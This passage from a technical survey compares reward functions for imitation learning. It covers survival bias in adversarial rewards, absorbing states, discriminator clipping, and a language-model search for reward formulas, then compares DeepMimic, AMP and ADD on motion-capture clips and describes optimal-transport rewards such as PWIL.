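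They also show how a trained discriminator can fail to correct the bias. In their example, an expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best discriminator for this learner outputs 0.5 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the learner's. The step back has zero reward but no penalty, and it lets the learner collect the reward for the step from 1 to 2 twice.

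AIRL's logit reward can be positive or negative, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that such rewards are unbiased. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) supports this by considering a perfect discriminator that gives +R for the expert's action and −R for any other. A learner that loops or takes a wrong shortcut then always earns less than one that follows the expert.

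The argument works for a learner that can already choose the expert's action, but a beginner mostly cannot. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in training the discriminator separates the two data sources easily, so nearly every reward is negative. If D is 0.17 at each step, the logit reward totals −32 over 20 steps and −161 over 100, so the walker again does better by falling quickly. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* itself warns that heavy penalties can push a learner to end the episode without finishing the task.

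Results from Chirra and colleagues fit this account. They tried three more formulas, derived from the Pearson, squared Hellinger and total variation divergences, which all give negative rewards whenever the learner visits a pair more often than the expert does. On two simplified Atari games with variable episode lengths, all three learners scored about the same as random play. On a walking task where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, the squared Hellinger learner closed 98% of the gap between random and expert performance.

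Fixing the episode length removes the bias but doesn't suit every task. Chirra and colleagues kept variable lengths in the games because fixed lengths made performance much worse.

### A learned reward for what comes after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) algorithm adds an artificial "absorbing" state that follows every true ending of an episode and leads only to itself. An extra input is 1 for this state and 0 for ordinary states, and the absorbing state's other inputs are all 0. DAC adds the state to both demonstrations and rollouts, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert ends episodes.

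In the arm example, absorbing steps make up 1 in 21 steps of a 20-step demonstration and 1 in 101 steps of a 100-step rollout. The density ratio is about 4.8, so D is 0.83 and the reward, −log(1 − D), is 1.76 for every step after the end. Hovering near the target earns only 0.69 per step even if the discriminator can't distinguish it from the expert's behaviour, so the arm now gets more reward by finishing.

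The opposite happens with the walker. If the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the learner's data, so the discriminator's score for that state drops. At D = 0.05, log D gives −3.00 per step from the fall onwards, which is worse than the −1.79 per step for continuing to stumble.

In principle, one could sum these endless rewards as r · γ/(1 − γ) and add the total to the last real step's reward. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate the value of the absorbing state.

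The DAC paper tests the method on two tasks for a simulated Kuka arm: touching a chosen block in as few steps as possible, and pushing one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations, while DAC quickly learned to imitate them. The published pseudocode for DAC uses the logit as its reward, so the change of formula may account for some of this improvement. DAC also reuses old data, so it needs far fewer environment steps to learn.

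Orsini and colleagues ran a broader test on ten tasks. In five of them, episodes varied in length and longer episodes tended to mean better performance. Without the absorbing state, −log(1 − D) performed much better than the other formulas on these five tasks. Adding the absorbing state removed that advantage. They call the absorbing state crucial for such environments.

With the absorbing state added, the logit worked best on every task whose demonstrations came from a trained agent, and log D was only slightly worse. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) worked best. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded. A bounded divergence puts only a finite penalty on any expert behaviour that the learner can't match, such as the timing of the human recordings. This explanation is still a guess, since the evidence again comes from only two tasks.

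### Very confident discriminators

The reward −log(1 − D) grows without limit as D approaches 1. It is 1.39 at D = 0.75, 4.61 at 0.99 and 9.21 at 0.9999. A single step at 0.9999 gives as much reward as 13 steps at 0.5. If the discriminator has overfitted to a few recorded poses, a walker can earn more by briefly passing through one of them than from a second of passable walking. These spikes also make it harder for the reinforcement learning algorithm to estimate long-run values.

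The other formulas are also unbounded. The logit grows at the same rate near D = 1 and falls just as steeply near 0. Log D is flat near 1 but drops steeply near 0. FAIRL's reward multiplies the negated logit by the density ratio, so it is −455 at D = 0.99 and about −92,000 at D = 0.9999.

One remedy is to clip extreme values. Ghasemipour and colleagues clipped the logit to between −10 and 10, which caps −log(1 − D) at about 10. FAIRL's reward can still fall to −220,000 under the same limits, so for FAIRL it makes more sense to clip the reward itself. However, clipping prevents the learner from distinguishing between pairs whose rewards exceed the cap. If −log(1 − D) is capped at 2, for example, every pair with D above 0.86 earns the same reward.

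Orsini and colleagues tried reward caps from 0.5 to 50, as well as no cap. Clipping helped FAIRL significantly, helped −log(1 − D) slightly, and did not help the other two rewards. Their best overall configuration used the logit without clipping. The spike in −log(1 − D) therefore seems to be a minor problem in practice, at least when the other settings are well chosen. AMP, the method for animated characters, avoids the spike by using a different formula whose reward cannot exceed 1.

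### Searching for a better formula

Chirra and colleagues asked whether a search could find a better formula than people had derived from divergences. They began with the four in the table and used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write new ones as short pieces of code. In each of ten generations, the search picked 20 random pairs of formulas and showed the model each pair's code and scores. For each pair, the model then wrote a new formula combining the strengths of both.

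To score a candidate, the researchers trained policies with it from scratch on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the resulting rollouts and the demonstrations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of data into the other. The ten best formulas went on to the next generation. The whole search covered 200 candidates in three hours, and the winner was

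r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1],

where x is the logit and sigmoid(x) is just D. The formula gives 0.68 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.006 for C, and it always lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot spike.

On Space Invaders, the new formula cut the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the score by 12.5%. Chirra and colleagues attribute this to how little it rewards poor behaviour. During training, most logits lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, where the policy was acting almost at random. At −2, GAIL's formula gives 18% of the reward it gives at 0, while the discovered formula gives less than 1%. They tested the explanation by using each of the formula's two factors alone. The sigmoid, which gives the most reward at low logits, did worst, the tanh factor came second and the product of the two did best.

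The formula mostly transferred to tasks outside the search. The researchers tried it on two other simplified games, Asterix and Breakout, and on five simulated bodies: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher. It beat all four original formulas on every task except Reacher, where AIRL's did better. It also kept its lead over GAIL on Space Invaders when they replaced the reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, with A2C.

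The new formula transferred less consistently across discriminator settings. Averaged over the three games, it scored higher than GAIL's in three of five regularization settings. It scored lower with no regularization (0.80 against 0.85, where 1 is the expert's score) and with an entropy bonus, which discourages confident outputs (0.61 against 0.73).

Part of the formula's success in the games may also come from survival bias, since its reward is always positive and losing ends the game. It had no such advantage on the five simulated bodies, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Its mean score there was still significantly better than its rivals', although its median was slightly below AIRL's.

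The search seems to have found a good general shape rather than a formula that did well by chance. A second run on Space Invaders produced similar curves, and the top five formulas from a run on Breakout included the same one, apart from a factor of two.

Chirra and colleagues say that their formula lacks theoretical guarantees because it does not correspond to a valid f-divergence, the family that includes both KL directions and Jensen-Shannon. Their claim that it matches no valid f-divergence looks too pessimistic. The formula always increases with the density ratio, and integrating any such formula yields an f-divergence that small policy updates reduce, just as they reduce the Jensen-Shannon divergence under −log(1 − D). A more serious limitation is that the formula stays the same throughout training, while the range of logits it must convert changes as the learner improves.

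## Tracking a reference motion compared with fooling a motion discriminator

Character animation allows a close comparison of discriminator and tracking rewards because researchers have applied both to the same simulated bodies and motion-capture clips, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO.

### How DeepMimic scores each frame

*DeepMimic* (2018) trains a simulated character to reproduce a motion-capture clip, usually between half a second and five seconds long. Thirty times a second, the policy sets a target angle for each joint, and a low-level controller turns these targets into torques. The reward compares the character with the clip's frame for that moment:

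r = 0.65 · r_pose + 0.1 · r_velocity + 0.15 · r_ends + 0.1 · r_centre.

Each term has the form exp(−αd), where d is a sum of squared errors:

| Term | What it compares | α | Example error | Value of the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Rotation of every joint | 2 | One joint 0.5 radians (29°) out | 0.61 |
| Velocity | Angular velocity of every joint | 0.1 | One joint 2 radians per second out | 0.67 |
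| Ends | Positions of the hands and feet | 40 | One foot 10 cm out | 0.67 |
| Centre | Position of the centre of mass | 10 | 10 cm out | 0.90 |

A character with all four of these errors at once would earn 0.65, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

Each term sums its errors before applying the exponential, so many small errors can lower it more than one large one. If 12 joints are each off by 0.2 radians (11°), the pose term drops to 0.38. The four terms add together, so a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Getting every joint velocity badly wrong lowers the reward by at most 0.1 per step.

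The policy also receives a phase variable, which rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end and returns to 0 if the motion repeats. Without it, the policy could not distinguish a character standing still before a kick from one standing still after it, although the reward requires different movements next. But the phase follows a fixed clock. If someone shoves the character in mid-stride, the clip keeps playing while the character recovers, so the reward penalizes any delay. *DeepMimic* acknowledges that this rigid timing limits how naturally the character can recover.

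### Starting in mid-air and stopping at a fall

DeepMimic starts each training episode from a random frame of the clip. If every episode began with the character standing, a backflip would be hard to learn. Until the character can land, jumping earns less than staying upright, so the algorithm learns not to jump. Starting some episodes in mid-air lets the character practise the landing first and experience the high rewards of a flip.

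DeepMimic ends an episode early, with no further reward, when a body part such as the torso or head touches the ground. Because every reward is positive, this rule creates a survival bias, which usefully discourages falling here. The rule also keeps the training data from filling up with samples of the character struggling on the ground.

*DeepMimic* reports what happened without each rule, as a share of the maximum possible reward:

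| Skill | Both rules | No random starts | No early endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Without early endings, training could settle on a character that fell over and mimed the motion while lying down. The scores in the table understate the importance of random starts. A character trained without random starts never learned to backflip. It made a small backwards hop while staying upright, yet collected 92% as much reward as one that did flip. Most of these figures come from one training run each, though the researchers saw consistent behaviour across repeated runs.

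### AMP's discriminator and its reward

*AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) replaced the frame-by-frame comparison with a discriminator. The discriminator receives features of two consecutive states and learns to distinguish the character's transitions from those in a collection of clips. The features are the velocity and rotation speed of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the body. They do not include the phase, the character's position in the world or which clip a transition came from, and the policy does not receive the phase either.

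The discriminator outputs an unrestricted number, D, instead of a probability. Training minimises the squared difference between D and a target, which is +1 for transitions from the clips and −1 for the character's own. The reward is

r = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²].

| D | Where this score lies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the target for recorded motion | 1 |
| 0 | Halfway between the targets | 0.75 |
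| −1 | At the target for the character's motion | 0 |

A discriminator score of 2 earns a reward of only 0.75, so the character gains nothing from pushing D past its target. Peng and colleagues chose squared errors to reduce the risk of saturation.

The ideal discriminator under this scheme outputs (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are again how often the expert and the learner make a transition. If A, B and C from the earlier example are transitions, their scores are 0.50, 0 and −0.67, and their rewards are 0.94, 0.75 and 0.31. The reward rises by 0.44 from C to B but by only 0.19 from B to A. AMP's reward therefore mainly steers the learner away from behaviour it produces more often than the expert does, as log D does.

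If the learner matched the clips perfectly, the discriminator's output D would be 0 everywhere and the reward would be 0.75 at every step. Trained discriminators differ from this, partly because AMP adds a gradient penalty and a replay buffer to stabilise training.

*Hiking in the Wild* (2026), on parkour for humanoid robots, still uses the same targets and reward, but it gives the discriminator short sequences of states instead of pairs so that the discriminator can capture more of the motion's dynamics.

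### Combining walking and punching clips

AMP's main advantage appears when the character also has a task. Peng and colleagues add a task reward, which specifies what the character should achieve, to the discriminator's "style" reward, which specifies how the character should move. Each reward has a weight of 0.5.

In their strike task, the character has to hit a target that may be some distance away. The training data were 15 clips from nine actors, about four minutes in total. Each clip showed either walking or punching, and none showed someone walking up to a target and punching it. The trained character still walked until it was within range and then threw a punch, earning an average of 73% of the maximum task reward.

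This works because the discriminator scores one transition at a time. Transitions within walking or punching resemble those in the corresponding clips, whatever order the motions come in. Only the brief change from walking to punching has no close counterpart in the data, and any style reward lost there is small compared with the task reward for hitting the target.

A basic tracking reward doesn't determine which frame of which clip the character should match at each moment. Earlier systems often used a separate motion planner to choose the frame, and the planner's quality could limit the character's performance.

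DeepMimic's own strike task was simpler. The target was always 0.6 to 0.8 metres away, so the character could hit it by adapting a single spinning-kick clip. With reward weights of 0.7 for tracking and 0.3 for the task, the character hit 99% of targets. It hit 19% when trained only to track and 55% when trained only on the task.

Staying close to a clip lowered the success rate on a second task, throwing a ball at a target. The character hit the target in 75% of trials when trained with both the imitation and task rewards, and in 93% with the task reward alone. But without the clip, it ran to the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it.

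*DeepMimic* also describes a way to track several clips without a planner. The reward at each step is the tracking reward for whichever clip the character matches best. This worked with five clips of walking and turning, and the character switched to the turning clips when it had to change direction. With very different motions, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of the clips, which resembles the mode collapse usually associated with discriminators.

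AMP can use more varied data, but its results still depend on which motions the clips show. Peng and colleagues trained a character to move at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, it learned to change gait as the target speed rose and earned 90% of the maximum task reward. It earned 46% with only walking clips, because it never learned to run, and 63% with only running clips.

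When the researchers added clips of people getting up from the ground, the character learned to recover from falls. If it fell forwards, it tucked into a roll to get up faster, although no clip showed that movement.

AMP was less reliable on some acrobatic clips. Given a frontflip clip, the character learned to shuffle forwards without falling and never flipped. This looks like survival bias again, since AMP's reward is never negative and a fall ends the episode. Peng and colleagues also warn that AMP is prone to mode collapse on large, varied datasets.

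### Letting a discriminator weigh the tracking errors

Choosing the weights in a tracking reward can take a lot of work. *AMOR* (2025) reports that tuning them for one dynamic motion took about a day, and that different parts of the motion needed different weights. *GPC* (2026), on general-purpose motor control, still uses a hand-weighted reward with five terms, each with a weight and a scale to choose. However, DeepMimic used one set of weights for 24 humanoid skills, so new clips don't always need that much tuning.

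Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, proposed learning the weighting instead. Their method, ADD, works as follows:

1. The algorithm subtracts the character's features from those of the clip at the same moment. The result is a list of errors, Δ, covering quantities such as joint positions, rotations and velocities.
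2. The discriminator learns to output a low probability for the character's errors and a high one for a list of zeros, which represents perfect tracking. The list of zeros is its only positive example.
3. The character's reward is −log(1 − D(Δ)).
4. PPO updates the policy.

ADD combines the two kinds of reward. It compares the character with the clip frame by frame, as DeepMimic does, but uses a discriminator to convert the errors into a single number. This discriminator is trained to detect whether the tracking error is zero, rather than whether a transition came from the clips, as in AMP.

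A discriminator trained to separate the walker's motion from perfect tracking gives the most weight to the errors that best distinguish the two. Suppose the walker's arms match the clip to within a degree but its feet land 10 cm out. The arm errors barely help the discriminator, but the foot errors help a lot, so it becomes more sensitive to them and the walker gains most by correcting its feet. Once it has corrected them, the discriminator's sensitivity shifts to the largest remaining errors. The discriminator can also respond to combinations of errors, which a weighted sum cannot.

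The discriminator could score zero error as 1 and any other error as 0, so that a small mistake would get the same reward as a large one. Zhang and colleagues use a gradient penalty to keep the score from changing so abruptly.

ADD did especially well on a "double kong", a five-second parkour clip in which the character vaults over boxes. Its characters cleared the boxes with an average position error of 3 cm, while DeepMimic's tripped and then ran in place, with an error of 22 cm. Hand-tuning DeepMimic's reward weights might have improved its result, since clearing the boxes depends on precise contact, which the general-purpose weights may not emphasise enough.

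The method also works without a clip. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a simulated four-legged robot on 12 objectives, including commands for speed and direction. The robot followed speed commands slightly less well than one trained with a hand-tuned reward, but its body was steadier and its movements smoother.

### The three methods on the same clips

*MimicKit* (Peng, 2025), an open-source library for motion imitation, compares AMP, DeepMimic and ADD on a simulated humanoid. For each clip, Peng trained five policies with each method, using a different random seed for each, and tested every policy for 4,096 episodes. The position error compares the character with the clip at the same moment. It averages the errors in each joint's position relative to the pelvis and in the pelvis's position in the world.

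| Motion | AMP (cm) | DeepMimic (cm) | ADD (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 13.2 ± 2.1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.9 ± 0.1 |
| Run | 16.3 ± 0.8 | 1.3 ± 0.2 | 16.5 ± 1.7 |
| Spinkick | 6.4 ± 1.0 | 7.8 ± 6.2 | 2.5 ± 0.0 |
| Cartwheel | 7.6 ± 0.6 | 14.4 ± 15.3 | 1.7 ± 0.0 |
| Backflip | 26.7 ± 1.5 | 11.1 ± 5.4 | 6.2 ± 0.1 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five seeds. These numbers are identical to those in the ADD paper, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Peng also co-wrote the papers that introduced all three methods.

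DeepMimic tracked walking and running very accurately in every run, but its results on the three acrobatic clips depended heavily on the seed. For the cartwheel, the standard deviation of the error is larger than the mean. Three good runs with an error of 2 cm and two failures with an error of 33 cm would produce almost exactly this mean and standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues report that about half of DeepMimic's runs got stuck in poor solutions on the cartwheel and backflip. AMP's lower average error on the cartwheel therefore doesn't mean that it tracks better than a successful DeepMimic run.

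ADD was accurate and consistent on four of the five clips but did badly on running. Its joint velocity error on that clip was 0.48 radians per second, slightly lower than DeepMimic's 0.58 and far lower than AMP's 2.81. Its limbs were moving much as they should, so most of its error probably came from the pelvis being in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the discriminator gives too little weight to the pelvis's position, because this accounts for only three numbers in a long list of errors and the gradient penalty prevents a much stronger response to them.

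ADD also failed on two acrobatic clips that are not in the table. The character stood still instead of doing a sideflip, and it lay down and got up again instead of rolling.

### Why the timing of the comparison matters

MimicKit's measure suits DeepMimic and ADD because both train the character to match the clip at each moment. It puts AMP at a disadvantage because AMP's policy has no phase or target frame to keep it in time with the clip, so the character can walk well but slightly too fast or too slowly. AMP's discriminator also receives no information about position in the world, so the reward doesn't correct drift. If a character with 12 joints matched the clip's pose perfectly but its pelvis was 1.7 metres behind, the error would be 13 cm, about the same as AMP's error for walking.

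The AMP paper used a more forgiving measure. Before calculating the error, Peng and colleagues applied dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the two motions in time to find their best alignment. They also measured joint positions only relative to the pelvis. These are their results, averaged over three seeds:

| Motion | Tracking (cm) | AMP (cm) | AMP's error ÷ tracking error | Same ratio in MimicKit |
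|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.1 | 1.7 | 15 |
| Run | 2.8 ± 0.2 | 7.5 ± 1.5 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Spinkick | 4.2 ± 0.1 | 5.8 ± 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Cartwheel | 3.9 ± 1.1 | 6.7 ± 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Backflip | 7.6 ± 2.1 | 15.0 ± 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

For walking and running, AMP's disadvantage shrinks from more than tenfold to less than threefold, so much of the gap in MimicKit probably comes from timing and drift. The backflip ratio hardly changes, which suggests that AMP has trouble with the movement itself. The experiments used different simulators and code, so the change in measure may not explain the whole difference.

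Even under the forgiving measure, tracking had a lower error than AMP on 18 of the 20 motions in the AMP paper, which included clips for a simulated dog and a T. rex. AMP had the lower error on the other two, a humanoid spin and a sideflip.

The better measure depends on the purpose. Time warping would hide a late step, which matters to an animator who needs a foot to land on a particular beat. For a game character that only has to walk convincingly, MimicKit's measure penalizes differences that no player would notice.

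Tracking methods normally end an episode when the character's pose strays too far from the clip. AMP cannot use this rule because it has no target frame, so Peng turned it off for all three methods in MimicKit's comparison. He notes that the rule generally makes tracking much more accurate and more consistent between seeds. The table therefore compares the rewards under similar conditions, but it probably understates how well DeepMimic and ADD work in practice.

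A character can also have a low average error without performing the skill. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two training algorithms on a 15-second clip of jumping. The policy trained with PPO had the lower position error, 18.0 cm against 18.6 cm, but kept both feet on the ground throughout. As with DeepMimic's backwards hop, averaging the error over all frames hid the missing jump.

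### How much designers still choose by hand

The survey by Li and colleagues challenges several common beliefs about the two kinds of reward. It contains no new experiments, but the results from DeepMimic, AMP and ADD provide some evidence.

Peng and colleagues' experiments support the survey's point that someone still has to choose a discriminator's features. When they removed joint velocities from AMP's discriminator, a character that was supposed to roll learned to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Velocities can in principle be inferred from two consecutive poses, but that was not enough. ADD also relies on a hand-chosen list of features, similar to the one DeepMimic uses.

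Discriminators don't fully remove the need to choose weights either. ADD's trouble with running shows that a feature can have too little influence even when nobody has given it a low weight. AMP also requires choosing how much style counts relative to the task. Peng and colleagues weighted the two equally, whereas the AMP-style baselines in *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) weight style at 0.1 and the task at 0.9. Those baselines also use different discriminator inputs, which are joint positions over five time steps.

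ADD seems to need less tuning than DeepMimic. When Zhang and colleagues switched from the humanoid to a simulated version of a small Sony robot, they had to retune DeepMimic's settings carefully to keep its tracking accurate. ADD then had lower errors than DeepMimic on the robot's kick and punch, but a higher error on walking (3.6 cm against DeepMimic's 1.3 cm).

Tracking rewards can also need less tuning than people often assume. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used four equally weighted tracking terms for position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. With one set of training settings, it produced controllers for sprinting, cartwheels and jumping spins on a real humanoid robot. The designer must still choose a scale for each term, which determines how quickly its reward falls as the error grows. The full reward also includes weighted penalties for jerky actions,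 collisions between body parts and pushing joints to their limits.

Li and colleagues reject the idea that only discriminator rewards can be combined with task rewards, and the 99% success rate of DeepMimic, a tracking method, in its strike task supports them. They accept that discriminators produce smoother transitions between motions than early tracking methods, which switched abruptly from one clip to another. Newer tracking methods can avoid this by giving the policy the upcoming target frames or a learned summary of the motion.

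It is harder to tell whether discriminators work better with large datasets. Zhang and colleagues used each method to train a single policy on more than an hour of varied motion. AMP's position error was 44 cm, while DeepMimic's and ADD's were just under 3 cm. They attribute AMP's poor results on large datasets to mode collapse, but the test would have been difficult for AMP in any case. The tracking policies received target frames showing which motion to perform, whereas AMP's policy received no information about which clip it would be compared with. The result shows that AMP can't reproduce a requested clip from a large collection. It is weaker evidence about whether AMP can use such a collection to perform a task, as it did with the 56 clips of walking, jogging and running.

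Li and colleagues suggest that success with large datasets depends more on how a method represents the motions than on which reward it uses. They also warn against judging methods by how natural or energy-efficient the results look, because both depend heavily on the recordings, and a smoother gait may come from a smoother demonstration rather than a better method.

### Fidelity and flexibility

Tracking rewards generally favour fidelity to the clip, and motion discriminators favour flexibility. Zhang and colleagues tested both qualities by training a character to imitate a walking or running clip while following changing commands for speed and direction:

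| Method | Run: position error (cm) | Run: velocity error (m/s) | Walk: position error (cm) | Walk: velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 18.8 | 0.81 | 11.7 | 0.37 |
| DeepMimic | 4.8 | 0.88 | 3.4 | 0.41 |
| ADD | 2.9 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 0.27 |

AMP followed the commands slightly better than DeepMimic, but its position errors were more than three times as large. ADD did best on both measures. For this task, Zhang and colleagues put the errors in speed and direction into the same list as the tracking errors, so ADD's discriminator learned to balance all of them. AMP and DeepMimic each used a separate task reward.

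This suggests that a method can be both faithful and flexible when the task calls for small changes to one clip. AMP's flexibility is most useful when the character must choose between clips or join them, which the test did not require.

Tracking can also adapt to large physical changes, provided the character still performs roughly the same motion. In *DeepMimic*, a character learned to jump down from a two-metre ledge by imitating someone landing on flat ground. Others learned a cartwheel and a spinning kick under the moon's gravity. *DeepMimic* also trained a simulated Atlas robot, almost four times as heavy as the original humanoid, on the same clips with the joint rotations copied across. Atlas learned the motions, although the humanoid's policies failed completely when run on it without retraining. Adapting a flat-ground walk to irregular stairs worked less well and produced an awkward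 gait.

Several newer tracking methods follow the reference motion less strictly when the task requires it. Li and colleagues describe one that adjusts the phase when the character isn't meeting its main objectives, and another that specifies only occasional keyframes with flexible timing. A third imitates the clip only while the character meets the task's requirements.

Liao and colleagues relax the spatial comparison between the robot and the reference motion. Pushes and differences between simulation and reality make a robot drift from its planned path, so they shift the target motion to the robot's current horizontal position and turn it to face the same way as the robot, leaving the target height unchanged. The robot can then continue the motion from where it is instead of moving abruptly back towards its original path. An optional extra term rewards returning to that path when position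 in the world matters.

One system gets most of its flexibility after reinforcement learning. It first trains accurate tracking policies, then uses them to train a diffusion model that generates states and actions together. At run time, an engineer can steer the model with a simple cost function, such as distance from a destination, without retraining it. A robot used this method to navigate between waypoints, follow a joystick and avoid obstacles. A system can therefore learn from a strict tracking reward and still perform tasks that the reference clips did not show.

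In 2026, researchers have continued to use discriminators to train humanoid robots, both for general styles of movement and for precise tracking. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes adversarial dynamics priors to help humanoids keep moving through disturbances. Aditya and colleagues used ADD's reward to train a Unitree G1 humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance. They chose it partly to avoid tuning weights by hand, and partly because their training method needs to calculate how small changes in the robot's motion affect the reward. The learned policies worked on the real robot without further training. The experiments compared training algorithms, not rewards, so they show that ADD can produce motions that work on hardware, but not that it does so better than a hand-weighted tracking reward.

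## Rewards from aligning whole trajectories

An alignment reward, unlike a tracking reward, first matches rollout frames to demonstration frames and then measures the distance between them. Most alignment rewards use optimal transport for the matching.

### Piles of earth and holes

If a rollout has T frames and the demonstration has N, each rollout frame is like a pile of earth weighing 1/T, and each demonstration frame is like a hole that holds 1/N. A pile is near a hole when the two frames show similar states. Optimal transport moves all the earth to fill every hole while minimizing the total of weight times distance moved.

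The cost matrix C contains the distance C(t, t′) between each rollout frame t and demonstration frame t′. A coupling μ specifies how much mass, μ(t, t′), moves from frame t to frame t′. Each row of μ sums to 1/T and each column to 1/N. The total cost of a coupling is the sum of C(t, t′) · μ(t, t′) over all pairs of frames. The optimal coupling, μ*, has the lowest total cost, which is the Wasserstein distance between the rollout and the demonstration.

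Each frame's reward is minus the cost of moving its own pile:

r(t) = −Σₜ′ C(t, t′) · μ*(t, t′).

Without discounting, these rewards sum to the negative of the Wasserstein distance between the rollout and the demonstration, so raising the total reward brings the whole rollout closer to the demonstration.

For a small example, let the states be points on a line. The demonstration visits 0, 3 and 7, and the learner visits 0, 4 and 1, in that order:

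| Learner's state | Distance to 0 | Distance to 3 | Distance to 7 | Best hole | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | −0.67 |

The distances add up to 5, and each pile weighs 1/3, so the plan's total weighted distance is 1.67. The pile at 4 is closest to the hole at 3 but goes to the hole at 7, because otherwise the pile at 1 would have to go there. A frame's reward therefore depends on the rest of the rollout, which can make the reward harder to learn from.

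Transport rewards measure distance even when the learner is far from the expert. If the two share no state-action pairs, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum whether the learner misses by a centimetre or a metre. The transport cost grows with the gap, so the reward can still distinguish the better of two bad rollouts early in training.

### Finding a plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm

Finding the exact optimum for long rollouts is expensive, so most methods use the Sinkhorn algorithm. It minimizes the transport cost minus ε times the entropy of the coupling, which is highest when the earth is spread evenly over the holes. The algorithm is short:

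1. Compute exp(−C(t, t′)/ε) for every pair of frames, which gives nearby pairs large values.
2. Rescale each row to sum to 1/T.
3. Rescale each column to sum to 1/N, which slightly upsets the rows.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the rows and columns both have the right sums.

A small ε gives nearly the optimal plan but takes more repetitions. A very large ε splits every pile equally among all the holes. In the example, this raises the cost from 1.67 to 3 and makes the rewards misleading. The learner's state at 4 gets the highest reward (−0.89) because it lies near the middle of the demonstration, while the state at 0 gets the lowest (−1.11) even though it exactly matches a demonstration state. A walker trained on such a plan would be rewarded for holding an average pose.

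Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, measured the effect of changing ε on five simulated bodies. Their method, OOPS, uses ε = 0.05. Reducing it to 0.005 lowered scores by at most 3%, but raising it to 0.5 lowered them by 11% to 59%. They conclude that an engineer can generally leave ε at a small default value.

### PWIL's greedy matching

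The optimal plan depends on every frame, so the learner gets no reward until the rollout ends. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, avoid the wait by moving each pile as soon as it appears. Their algorithm, PWIL, works as follows:

1. At the start of each rollout, every demonstrated state-action pair is an empty hole of size 1/N.
2. After each action, PWIL moves the new pile into the nearest hole that still has room.
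3. If the hole fills up, PWIL removes it from the list and moves any remaining earth to the next-nearest hole.
4. PWIL adds up the distance times the weight for each move, which gives the frame's cost c, and converts c into a reward.

The method matches each new rollout frame to the nearest unused demonstration frame if the rollout and demonstration have the same number of frames, or to the two nearest unused frames if the demonstration has twice as many.

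On the line, the learner's first state fills the hole at 0. The state at 4 fills the hole at 3, at a distance of 1, because the algorithm assigns each state before the next one arrives. The state at 1 must then fill the last hole, at 7, which is a distance of 6. The total is 7, compared with 5 for the optimal plan. Dadashi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has the same totals.

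The reward is

r = α · exp(−βTc / √(|S| + |A|)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of state and action dimensions. They set both α and β to 5 for all their simulated bodies. The factor T cancels the weight of 1/T in each pile, and the square root compensates for distances being larger in bodies with more joints. PWIL measures each dimension in standard deviations of the expert's data, which is 2.87 for the states 0, 3 and 7. Ignoring actions, the learner's three steps earn 5, 0.87 and 0.0001. The last step earns almost nothing, although the learner is only 1 away from a demonstrated state, because its earlier steps have already used both nearby holes.

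GAIL needs an inner optimization because the policy is trained to reduce a difference that the discriminator must first learn to detect. Some transport methods have the same structure, such as Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning (WAIL), which uses the "dual" form of the Wasserstein distance and trains a network to find the function that best separates expert from learner. PWIL starts from the "primal" form, which minimizes the transport cost over all valid plans. No valid plan has a lower cost than the best one, so the cost of PWIL's greedy plan is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Training the policy to lower this bound requires neither a second network nor the best plan.

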